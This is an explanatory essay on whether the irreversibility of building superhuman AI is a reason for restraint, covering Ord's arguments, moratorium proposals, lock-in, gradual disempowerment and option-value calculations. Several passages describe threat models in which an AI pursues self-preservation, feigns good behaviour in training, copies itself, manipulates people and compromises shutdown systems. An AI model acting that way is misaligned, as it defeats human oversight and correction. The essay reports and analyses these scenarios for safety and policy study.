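# Irreversibility as a reason for restraint in building superhuman AI

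## The argument and where it comes from

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, though the largest AI companies are working towards it. Some philosophers, scientists and politicians argue that building it would be irreversible, and that this alone is a strong reason to hold off until people know much more about what would follow. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's future, is among the best known of them. Supporters of the argument usually compare superhuman AI with nuclear weapons.

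In this argument, a step is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would take so much money, effort or time that nobody would. For example, a company can delete a model from its own servers. But once it has released open weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, published for anyone to copy and run), it would have to find and delete every copy in the world, which is possible in principle but probably hopeless in practice.

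People worry most about two kinds of permanent outcome, loss of control and lock-in. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems they have built. Lock-in means that a particular arrangement of values, power or institutions keeps itself in place indefinitely. The two can occur together, but lock-in can also occur without loss of control, for example if a government used perfectly obedient AI to keep itself in power permanently. The proposed remedy is restraint, which means deliberately not building something one could build, or building it more slowly.

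### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Building superhuman AI may be irreversible.
2. The outcome may be very bad.
3. Waiting teaches people something that bears on the choice.
4. Waiting is itself reversible, since people who hold off now can still build later.
5. So people should wait.

An irreversible step gives us a reason to wait when it might be permanently bad and waiting might show whether it is. Irreversibility alone is not enough. Proving a theorem is irreversible, but nobody thinks mathematicians should hold off for that reason. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra value of keeping a choice open while information arrives.

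Estimates of how bad the outcome might be are stark and rest on judgement. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), chief scientist of the new research organisation Resolution, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. His figure seems to reflect missing evidence more than settled pessimism. According to Reed's summary of his June 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving said that AI companies' plans for alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want) might work, but he has not seen compelling evidence that they would keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, goes further. It predicts human extinction if researchers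 build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding and methods. That condition gives a reason to wait, because understanding and methods can improve.

Waiting may not improve them, and developers may not be able to wait and then simply resume. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, raised both doubts with Ord in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026. Wiblin thinks that a halt in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing, partly because the models of the time were too weak to help with safety research. If he is right, some of the learning comes from building. He also worries that chip production would continue during a halt, so developers would rush to catch up once it ended, with more companies close together at the limit and more reason for each to hurry. Some harms of waiting would also be permanent, such as the deaths during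 a delay of people with diseases that AI would have helped to cure.

### Ord's version

Ord built irreversibility into his central concept, existential catastrophe, which he defines in *The Precipice* (2020) as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* sets this definition beside two older ones by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, both based on permanent loss. Ord explains losing our potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. This could mean a world without humans, one where civilisation has collapsed and cannot recover, or one where civilisation is intact under a terrible order that nobody can escape. A war that killed billions would not count if the survivors could eventually rebuild. Philosophers disagree on the details, and Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the rival definitions and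 asks, among other things, whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value.

The argument extends to AI through the claim that humans decide the fate of orangutans and blackbirds, rather than the reverse, because humans are more intelligent and better able to communicate, learn and work together. Something more intelligent than humanity would remove that advantage. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, March 2020) reports Ord's estimate of a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within the century and, if they do, an 80% chance that humanity comes through the transition still in charge of its future. The chance of losing that control for the worse is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, which made up more than half of his one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe from all causes this century. These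 estimates date from 2020, before ChatGPT, and should not be taken as a current forecast.

In an interview about the book for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Ord told Andy Fitch that existential risks by definition rule out learning by trial and error, since after such a catastrophe there is no next time in which to do better. He grants that fixing problems as they arise has worked well for most technologies. Existential risks also can't be measured in the usual way. Pinning down a 1% chance by experiment might take a thousand trials, and here nobody gets even one failure to learn from, so people have to reason from whatever indirect evidence they have. Ord made two concessions that critics of restraint could quote. He admitted that this kind of reasoning can overreact, and that institutions determined never to fail could diminish humanity's potential in another way. He also thinks the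 benefits of new technologies so far have far exceeded their everyday harms.

By July 2026 his emphasis had moved towards consent. In the 80,000 Hours interview he worried that people might "condemn all future generations that could ever live" to the yoke of superintelligent entities. He thinks at least half of the people on Earth should consider building superintelligence a good idea before anyone does it, and that the conversation has to reach well beyond Silicon Valley and the West. This objection is separate from the one about danger, and it rests on irreversibility. A hasty decision by a few people is normally excusable because others can overturn it later. For the same reason he prefers a moratorium to a pause. A moratorium stays in force until people decide there is good reason to lift it, while a pause ends after a set time unless somebody renews it.

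### From a single launch to a gradual climb

The idea that one machine could determine everything that happens afterwards is about sixty years old. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that retellings often omit.

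In Good's story, as Ord retells it, researchers have to reach ultraintelligence by their own efforts before the process starts. Around 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also co-wrote *The Problem*, suggested that a program well below human level might be enough if it were good at improving its own code. Somebody would run the program on itself in a loop and perhaps find a superintelligent system the next day. This is the clearest case of the irreversible step, because the programmers would need to have understood human values, and got the machine to care about them, before starting the loop, when the machine could not yet read English. Ord recalls noticing, about 15 years ago, how much of the danger came from this one mechanism, and wondering whether there should be a moratorium on it.

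Ord now thinks that events have taken a somewhat safer course. AI companies employ thousands of people who work alongside AI systems, and the systems are taking over the work gradually, beginning with coding and simple experiments. Along the way, people can watch, correct mistakes, and use interpretability tools (methods for working out what happens inside a model). Ord compares this to growing an unfamiliar tree. A gardener who checks the leaves every day has a much better chance of success than one who must design a watering machine in advance and then rely on it. He thinks AI improving AI is unlikely to produce an explosion in capabilities, but he finds the possibility credible enough to be one of the biggest issues in the field.

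This complicates the argument more than it may appear to. With no launch there is no obvious moment at which to refuse, and people who build gradually learn things along the way that people who wait do not. But a gradual path can still end in a place nobody can come back from, and Ord sees four ways in which self-improvement makes the path more dangerous:

- It may speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, so that people reach each level of capability less prepared.
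- A model with hidden aims of its own could pass them on to the successor it helps to build.
- Society may skip the intermediate systems whose smaller failures would have taught it something.
- The first company through may gain such a lead that power ends up in very few hands, which gives every company a reason to race.

Building superhuman AI may also involve more than one hard-to-reverse step. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a period in which AI compresses a century of technological progress into a few years, and people face hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession about issues from new weapons to AI-enabled autocracy. In that case, declining to build one particular machine would address only part of the problem, though slowing the whole process might address more of it.

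### From principles to a proposed ban

The argument became a public demand in stages. In 2017, AI researchers and others met at Asilomar in California and drew up the Asilomar AI Principles. One principle is that advanced AI could be among the most important changes in history, and that people should plan for it and manage it with a matching level of care. Another is that the effort put into addressing a risk should match the expected harm, meaning its probability multiplied by the stakes. According to Ord, the signatories included Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, all of whom have led companies building the technology.

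Neither principle requires anyone to stop. Ord, who signed them, reaches that conclusion by adding that in 2023 the leading companies had alignment teams of about ten people, which is clearly not commensurate with the risk. He also argues that even if someone is 99% sure that AI will not cause extinction, the remaining 1%, applied to some eight billion people, amounts to 80 million expected deaths, before counting anyone not yet born. He compares this with the death toll of the Second World War. The calculation shows that a small probability can justify a great deal of effort, but whether that effort should take the form of waiting depends on what waiting would achieve.

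The open letter of March 2023 moved from calling for care to calling for delay. Its signatories asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months, and cited the Asilomar principle in support. Ord signed it and took "at least" to mean that the halt should last until humanity was putting in a commensurate effort, though he conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Most people remember the proposal as a six-month pause, and Wiblin, who did not sign, judged it on that basis.

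The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 dropped the time limit. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), Des Browne, a former British Defence Secretary, explains why he signed and counts more than 800 other prominent signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The consensus condition treats delay as a way to learn, as the numbered argument does. The public support condition would apply even to a system that everyone knew to be safe. Ord signed this statement too, and he accepts that it draws no clear line between permitted and forbidden systems. He answers that people can first agree not to develop superintelligence, and then argue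 about how close to it they are willing to go.

### Who makes the nuclear comparison

People use the nuclear comparison to make several points, and only some of them concern irreversibility. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, quoted by Bensinger and colleagues, which ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement compares these dangers by scale, and a danger can be enormous without being permanent.

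Ord himself is careful with the comparison to nuclear weapons. He dates the present era of self-made existential risk from the atomic bomb, but in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) he treats the bomb as a case study in how people develop a world-changing technology. He warns of "major dis-analogies" with newer technologies. Governments built the bomb for a total war, whereas the newer technologies are not weapons and companies may do much of the work. He advises reading the history as another traveller's account of a nearby land rather than as a map. His claim that superhuman AI could be irreversible rests on the loss of human control and does not depend on the comparison with the bomb.

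Ord comes closest to joining the two subjects when he discusses the summer of 1942. The physicist Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might, in theory, set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans and burn the world. Further calculations persuaded Teller and his colleagues that it could not happen. Ord gives them credit for checking, but objects that wartime secrecy prevented any external review. He also thinks it was arguably not for one nation, let alone a handful of scientists, to settle the matter for the rest of humanity. And he trusts the calculation less than its good outcome might suggest he should. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists at Los Alamos misjudged how one form of lithium would behave, and the bomb exploded with three times the force they had predicted. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, opens a talk on the risks of superintelligence with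 the same test.

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk against the idea of runaway machine intelligence, also tells the story of the burning atmosphere. It says the physicists were confident the atmosphere would not ignite because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. That explanation is awkward for sceptics, because nobody has laws of that quality for predicting what a superhuman AI would do. But the comparison also raises a problem for those who urge restraint, since Teller's worry was about a definite physical process that someone could write down and check, and the worry about AI is much harder to specify.

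Browne presses the comparison with nuclear weapons hardest. In his RUSI commentary, he calls the threat analogous in scale to nuclear war, then argues that nuclear weapons are the milder case because they cannot improve themselves, copy themselves or resist being shut down. He expects superintelligent systems to be capable of all three, but offers no experiment to support this prediction. If he is right, the difference affects what people could undo. Governments that built nuclear weapons could still choose whether to fire them, and none has used one in war since 1945. People who built a system that resists shutdown might not get a separate choice about whether to use it.

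## Conceptual analysis: what exactly could not be undone

People who call superhuman AI irreversible may mean any of six outcomes. Humanity could go extinct, or it could survive but lose control of its AI systems. Dangerous knowledge could spread too widely for anyone to contain it. Societies could come to rely on AI so heavily that people lose their influence, or one group could use AI to make its own power or values permanent. People could also create AI systems with moral standing, so that switching them off would be wrong. These outcomes differ in how long they would last, who could reverse them and what reversing them would take. Guarding against one can also make another more likely.

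### How much an act forecloses

Calling something irreversible tells us very little by itself. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody can use that oil during those years. So anyone can make any option sound irreversible, including waiting, by describing it narrowly enough.

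Sunstein separates two meanings that are more useful. An effect is literally irreversible if it is impossible or extremely difficult to restore the earlier state on a timescale that matters. He suspects this is a matter of degree, since people can restore even a lost forest if they spend enough. Economists usually use the word for sunk costs, which nobody can recover after paying them. For example, an AI company that builds a data centre can't get all its money back, but it can still switch off the computers.

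Some permanent changes, such as losing a wisdom tooth or proving a theorem, call for no special care because nothing serious is lost. A sunk cost matters because whoever pays it gives up option value, the value of being able to wait for better information. Sunstein thinks option value fails to explain why people mind so much about the extinction of a species. They believe that something unique has been lost, and that it is different in kind from money. Many people would probably feel the same way about humans no longer governing themselves, even if everyone became richer.

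The argument for restraint therefore needs some measure of how much of the future an act rules out. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers a rough one. It calls a development a "grand challenge" if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the gap between immediate, painless extinction and the best future that a perfectly moral and cooperative civilisation could produce. A technology that let a regime permanently take 1% of all resources could count, although most of the future would remain open. The risk of a stable world dictatorship would count even if a revolution had a very small chance of succeeding. Ord's definition handles that case less well, because humanity would technically still have its potential. Nobody can calculate these values precisely, but the dictatorship example shows why a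 loss shouldn't count as reversible just because there is a remote chance of recovery.

### Extinction and loss of control

Extinction is the simplest case, because nobody would be left to reverse it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes two ways it could happen. AI systems might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building rival systems, or people might die as a side effect of AI systems pursuing goals that don't provide for human survival. Scher and colleagues contrast extinction with dangers they think humanity could probably survive, such as economic upheaval, wars, engineered diseases and extreme concentrations of power. But humanity could survive a disaster without recovering from it, and a concentration of power could also be permanent.

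*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of an AI system. Developers can't specify exactly what they want, so they build a system whose goals differ from their own. Almost any goal gives the system a reason to keep running, gather resources and preserve its goals, because it can't achieve a goal after somebody has switched it off or altered it. The system then becomes far more capable, perhaps by improving itself. When people notice the problem and try to correct it, the system can anticipate what they will try, and it resists.

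Today a developer can withdraw a misbehaving model and fix it, much as a carmaker recalls a faulty car. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain how this remedy could stop working. A more capable system might behave well throughout training in order to gain power later. By the time anyone found out, it might have made many copies of itself and compromised the systems designed to shut it down.

People might then remain without control for as long as the AI systems kept running and remained more capable than humans. They could regain it only if those systems handed it back, broke down or were overpowered by other AI systems. Even while reversal was still possible, it could cause serious harm. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that a system might become so embedded in power grids, financial networks and communications that shutting it down would disrupt much of society. This explains how people could lose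 control permanently, but doesn't estimate how likely that is, which is a separate question that evidence from present AI systems can inform.

### Knowledge that nobody can recall

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, thinks AI systems are hard to contain because they consist largely of ideas. Even if one company built a completely safe superhuman system, other people would use the same ideas to build their own, and some of them would be incompetent or have a different notion of safety. Nielsen doubts, for example, that Vladimir Putin shares his view of what is safe. Costs also fall quickly. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, took a large team and a lot of money to build, but a few years later small open source groups were getting better results on modest budgets. Developers also can't count on their safeguards surviving, as people soon worked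 out how to remove those in the image generator Stable Diffusion.

This kind of knowledge probably lasts as long as civilisation does, since one surviving copy or one person who remembers the method is enough to preserve it. A particular set of weights may matter for only a few years, until better models replace it, but nobody can take the weights back either.

Governments might still be able to control how people use the knowledge. Training the most capable models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and Scher and colleagues want inspectors to track these chips. This would involve intrusive monitoring. Nielsen fears that keeping every future system safe would require an all-seeing surveillance regime. Scher and colleagues accept that their own proposal opens some paths to authoritarian rule, though they believe the present course opens more. They also warn that inspectors could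 no longer be confident of finding a secret project if chips spread more widely or the few bottlenecks in their supply disappear.

### Dependence that builds up gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without any AI system seizing it. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. In the United States, for example, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. A government funded by oil revenue instead of taxes has less need to listen to its citizens. If AI did most of the work, many governments could be in a similar position.

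This outcome can happen even if nobody wants it. A company that hands decisions to faster AI systems gains customers, so its competitors do the same, and governments face similar pressure from other governments. Individuals and companies stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. That makes the change harder to reverse, because fewer people can take the work back.

Efforts to repair one part of society can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income. People can still buy food, but the government now supports its citizens instead of depending on them, so they have less influence over it. In the milder version of the scenario, people may be richer than they are today but lose most of their influence over what happens. In the harsher version, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities.

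Each step looks reversible for a long time. A company could rehire its staff, and a parliament could insist on human judges. But a country that did this alone might fall behind the others, so turning back would get harder every year. It would eventually require most governments to act together, and it could become impossible. Kulveit and colleagues call the possible result "effectively irreversible", though they think people can still intervene now. Nobody knows how long that will remain true, and they list the thresholds beyond which human influence would fail as a question for research.

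Their case rests on plausible mechanisms and historical parallels rather than measurements. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. But mass unemployment could cause unrest or a collapse in spending that stops investment in AI while people still have the power to respond. The decline might also end abruptly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes smaller disruptions that weaken society until some critical event sets off a catastrophe.

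This outcome is a problem for supporters of restraint because it doesn't require superhuman AI. Systems that merely did most jobs more cheaply than people might be enough to cause it, so a ban that applied only to superintelligence might do nothing to prevent it.

### Lock-in of power or values

Dictators today depend on officials, soldiers and police who may desert them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI systems loyal to the ruler would remove this check. Religions and political institutions have lasted for centuries partly because people can copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged. A regime could similarly store a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so that loyalty never faded.

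A group might reach this position from a small lead. If two economies grow at the same steady percentage rate, the richer one stays ahead by a constant ratio, but if their growth accelerates, the ratio rises. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy example, each economy follows the curve e^(t²), where t is time, and the leader is one unit of time further along. The leader's economy is then e^((t+1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t+1) times as large as its rival's, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. The example shows how a temporary lead could become decisive without anyone making a further mistake, though it doesn't show that real economies will grow like this.

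Such a regime could last indefinitely, though an unchanging AI workforce might cope badly with unforeseen conditions. The rulers could also give up power voluntarily. Rival states might remove them by war, but a world government would have no rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider the settlement of other star systems, which is much more speculative than an automated police force. They think star systems would be easier to defend than to attack, so whoever arrived first might keep them forever.

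Well-meaning people could cause lock-in too. Two countries might agree to have AI systems enforce a treaty between them, and could remain bound by it even after both regretted it.

### Duties to AI systems

It might be wrong to switch off an AI system even if doing so is easy. Nobody knows what makes a being conscious, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to build vast numbers of AI systems without agreeing on whether they are sentient. Commercial pressures will make the question harder to settle, because customers want companions that seem to have feelings, while developers have reason to train systems to deny having any or to say that they enjoy serving people. If some of these systems have moral standing, their makers will, much like parents, have taken on duties that they can't cancel by changing their minds.

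It is unclear how far such duties would rule out a shutdown. A developer that keeps a model's weights can run it again later with its memories intact, so switching it off may be more like putting it to sleep than killing it. Keeping the weights would presumably cost little, while running every system forever could be very expensive. The duties might last as long as the system or its stored copy existed.

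Legislators could repeal any legal rights they had granted to AI systems, but the moral claim behind those rights would remain, and repeal might be politically difficult. If every running copy of an AI system had a vote, most political power would go to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that granting AI systems more freedom could speed up human disempowerment, but they also think it could give those systems less reason to deceive people or seize power. This uncertainty gives even people who do not fear AI a reason to wait, because it is easier not to create a being than to work out afterwards what they owe it.

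### Would people get a chance to stop?

Critics reply that people would have several opportunities to intervene before any of this became permanent. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the objection from public remarks. The psychologist Steven Pinker answers the prospect of an all-powerful doomsday computer with "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips until the economy was fully automated, so it would want to preserve people as they want to preserve plants that produce oxygen. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning that AI posed an existential risk, mostly through malicious use.

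Swoboda and colleagues are not convinced that people would still have opportunities to stop a superintelligence once it existed. They argue that it could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and leave backups of itself around the world. This argument relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence, since a system that is better than humans at nearly everything will also be better at avoiding shutdown. The argument by Richards and his co-authors is stronger for a system only somewhat more capable than people, which would probably stop running if it killed the workers who kept its power stations going.

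The opportunities to intervene before superintelligence look better, but people would have to recognise them and agree to use them. New abilities sometimes appear in AI models without warning, and the tools for examining a model's inner workings can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Change can also be fast. Bensinger and colleagues recall that, within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professional players of the board game Go to never losing one to the best. With change that fast, the last good moment to intervene might pass before anyone recognised it.

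People can also notice an opportunity and fail to take it. An economy run by robots would be hard to miss, because somebody would have to build the robots, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect construction to start relatively gradually. But they also expect it to be enormously profitable, and think it could go ahead even if only a few countries were willing. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar point about the open letter of March 2023, which proposed a pause that no leading AI company joined.

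The objection weakens the idea that everything depends on one launch, but it doesn't count against restraint itself. Pinker also advises restraint, and he differs from Ord mainly in how easy he thinks restraint would be.

### Never building as a permanent loss

Waiting could also have permanent consequences. Sunstein warns that there are often irreversible losses whichever option we choose. A country that burns less fossil fuel may build more nuclear power stations, which carry lasting dangers, and it can't recover the money it spent on cutting emissions. With AI, the deaths during a delay are one such loss, but the larger worry is that humanity never builds superhuman AI and is permanently sicker, poorer and less capable than it could have been. This might count as an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, because humanity could lose most of its potential without anybody being killed.

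A moratorium could drift into that outcome, since scientists might never reach the broad consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence requires. The agencies enforcing it would develop an interest in their own survival, and researchers who knew the field would retire. Scher and colleagues want their proposed halt to last only until developers can proceed safely, which could take decades, but they can't ensure that later governments would lift it then. A pandemic or war that more capable AI could perhaps have prevented might also destroy civilisation during the halt.

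Still, extinction needs nothing to maintain it, whereas a ban lasts only as long as people enforce it. Nielsen's point about ideas and falling costs suggests that breaking a ban would tend to get cheaper over time. Humanity would never build superhuman AI only if something else permanently prevented it, such as a world government with total surveillance or a collapse from which nobody recovered. Supporters of restraint can therefore fairly say that waiting is easier to reverse than building, but this claim weakens as enforcement becomes more powerful. If governments used AI to make the ban unbreakable, the ban would itself be a form of lock-in.

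### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a test for status quo bias, which is an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They were criticising opponents of medically safe methods for making people more intelligent, and they drew on psychological research into the bias. In one experiment, researchers gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered everybody the chance to swap. About 90% kept what they had. In another, Californian electricity customers with very reliable service mostly preferred to keep it at its existing price, and customers with unreliable service mostly preferred to keep theirs. Only about 6% of each group wanted the other group's arrangement.

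Under the test, someone who thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad must say whether decreasing it would be bad too. If they answer yes, they need to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. Without a good explanation, we should suspect status quo bias. Few people who oppose greater human intelligence want to make everybody slightly less intelligent, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that the opponents need to give such an explanation.

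Someone could put the same challenge to Ord. He doesn't want superhuman AI now, and he presumably doesn't want to destroy the AI that already exists, so why should today's level be the right one? He can answer that he doesn't claim it is. His proposal is about when to build and on what conditions, and companies are now building as fast as they can. If the challenge is about the speed of development, Ord wants to reduce it. Anyone who thinks that going either faster or slower would make things worse would then have to explain why the current speed is right.

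He could also appeal to risk, which Bostrom and Ord accept as a possible way to meet the challenge. But they argue that uncertainty favours leaving things alone only if the expected harms exceed the expected benefits, and that people tend to find the harms easier to imagine. They picture a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, science or music. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't show that the expected harms are greater, because the benefits of superhuman AI might also be permanent.

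The argument for restraint is stronger if waiting allows learning. In their discussion of risk, Bostrom and Ord compare making a change with not making it. They don't consider making it later, after finding out more, which is what a moratorium is supposed to allow. They also treat the disadvantages of a transition as temporary and its benefits as permanent, which would be wrong if the transition might end in extinction. Their example assumes a safe procedure, whereas safety is the main thing in dispute with AI. Superhuman AI would also be a very large change, and they concede in a footnote that their test is less conclusive about such changes, since a wide range of possible levels is more likely to have its best level somewhere in the middle.

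The test covers only whether the consequences would be good, so it doesn't address Ord's argument about consent, which concerns whether anyone has the right to bring them about. The version based on danger passes if waiting would teach people something useful. Passing would be much harder for someone who would still refuse superhuman AI after decades of convincing evidence that it was safe and beneficial, merely because nobody could undo it.

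## Decision theory: when irreversibility makes waiting worthwhile

The value of waiting depends on what people would learn and what they could do with the knowledge. Economists worked out how to calculate it in two papers about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. In both cases, building would permanently remove the option of preserving the land, while waiting would keep both options open.

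Analysts at the time usually replaced the uncertain future benefits with their average, then picked the option with the higher total. Henry proved that this method leads to too many irreversible decisions, even for people who don't mind risk, because it ignores the chance to change course. A government that keeps the forest can still build the road if it later learns that few people value the forest, but once it has built the road, it can't restore the forest if it learns that the forest was precious.

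### The two-period formula

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reasoning in two periods. In the first, a planner either develops the land or leaves it wild. Before the second, the planner learns some fact θ that affects how much each use of the land is worth. Write B(1, θ) for the second-period value of developed land and B(0, θ) for that of wild land. A planner who waits, learns θ and then picks the better use can expect

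E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}],

where E means the average over everything θ might turn out to be. A planner who waits but learns nothing must pick one use for every case, and can expect only

max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}.

Option value is the first quantity minus the second. It can't be negative, because picking the better use in each case does at least as well on average as picking one use for all of them. Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older idea about risk aversion, but many economists now drop the "quasi".

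People who expect to learn more later should therefore be less willing to take an irreversible step now. This is called the irreversibility effect. But Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's own warning that an action's being irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". Irreversibility lowers the net benefit of acting now, and people then have to weigh that reduced benefit as they would in any other decision.

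### A worked example

Suppose that superhuman AI is worth +100 to humanity if it is safe and −400 if it is not, that it has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and that never building it is worth 0. These numbers are invented. Building now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50, so an analyst who considered only expected value would build it.

Now suppose that waiting one period reduces all value by 10%. If people learn for certain during that period whether the AI is safe, they will build it only if it is, and waiting is worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 100) = 81. If they learn nothing, they will build it anyway, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45. Option value is the difference, 36. The advantage of waiting over building now is smaller, at 31, because delay reduces the value of building from 50 to 45. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their note because another economist, Freeman, had confused these two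 quantities and concluded that option value could be negative, when only the advantage of waiting can be.

Waiting would probably reveal only some unsafe cases. If it reveals a fraction d of them and raises no false alarms, it is worth 45 + 36d. This exceeds 50 when d is above about 0.14, so waiting is better even if people would catch only one unsafe system in seven.

| Situation | Build now | Wait one period |
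|---|---|---|
| People learn everything | 50 | 81 |
| People learn nothing | 50 | 45 |
| People catch half of unsafe cases | 50 | 63 |
| People learn everything, but could undo a bad outcome for a loss of 20 | 88 | 81 |
| People learn everything, but a rival has a 38% chance of building first, with an outcome worth 0 | 50 | 50 |

The fourth row shows how irreversibility changes the decision. The chance of a bad outcome is still 10%, but people can undo it with a loss of only 20, so building now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88. It's then better to build now and fix any problem that appears than to accept the loss from a delay.

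The chance of a bad outcome matters too. With the original payoffs, perfect learning justifies waiting whenever that chance is above about 2.4%. Above 20%, building now is worse than never building, so rejecting it doesn't require the idea of option value. At Irving's figure of 50%, building now would be worth −150. The argument from irreversibility therefore matters most to people who think superhuman AI would probably turn out well, because they have the most reason to go ahead and option value may still give them a reason to wait.

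Waiting is worth less if a rival may build in the meantime. If the rival's AI would leave humanity with an outcome worth 0, waiting with perfect learning is worth 81 × (1 − r), where r is the chance that the rival builds first, and building now is better once r exceeds about 38%. The same calculation applies if r is the chance that a moratorium is never lifted, since never building is also worth 0. The threshold depends on how bad the rival's AI would be. If it were as safe as one's own and benefited everybody equally, the rival building first would be no worse than building now, and waiting would still be the better choice. This calculation leaves out how rivals react to each other, which requires game theory.

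People can also use option value to decide when to stop waiting. Suppose each period of waiting exposes half of the unsafe cases still hidden. Waiting one period is then worth 63, two periods 64.8 and three periods about 62. People should therefore wait two periods and then build any system that still looks safe, although about one in 37 such systems would be unsafe. If learning slowed, they should stop sooner. The answer also depends on the assumed 10% loss from each period of delay, and Bostrom has tried to count the losses from delay in lives.

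### Making AI safer during the wait

In the example, waiting lets people learn whether AI is safe but doesn't make it safer. Supporters of restraint usually hope it will do both. If research during the wait repaired a fraction m of unsafe systems, and people learned nothing else, waiting would be worth 45 + 45m, making it the better choice if m exceeded about 0.11.

Nobody knows what m would be. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes this the central problem for a regulator who promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit the delay. In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable models and research on safety. The model's numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They imply a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI if the company goes at full speed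 and takes 18 months to get from a system that automates all software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts.

To stay under the cap, safety researchers would have to cut the danger from the final model about 57-fold, or halve it almost six times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months with all the company's computing power, so the full reduction takes about 17 months. If development may finish at most a year late, the company has 30 months. The regulator therefore can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. If it is somewhat more productive than that, the company could first put all its computing power into safety and then follow its normal development path. That would cut the chance of catastrophe to 8%, and customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

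Gan also separates the danger of having a model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of upgrading to a stronger one. Slower development spreads the same upgrades over more months, so unless people use the extra time to reduce these dangers, it adds to the danger of use and leaves the danger of the upgrades unchanged.

### When better information makes people less careful

Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) examined how general the irreversibility effect is. The effect always holds for an all-or-nothing choice like the one in the worked example. Someone who has already taken the irreversible step can't use new information, so the prospect of more information can only favour waiting. Epstein found that the effect also holds for a planner who can pave over any share of a stretch of farmland.

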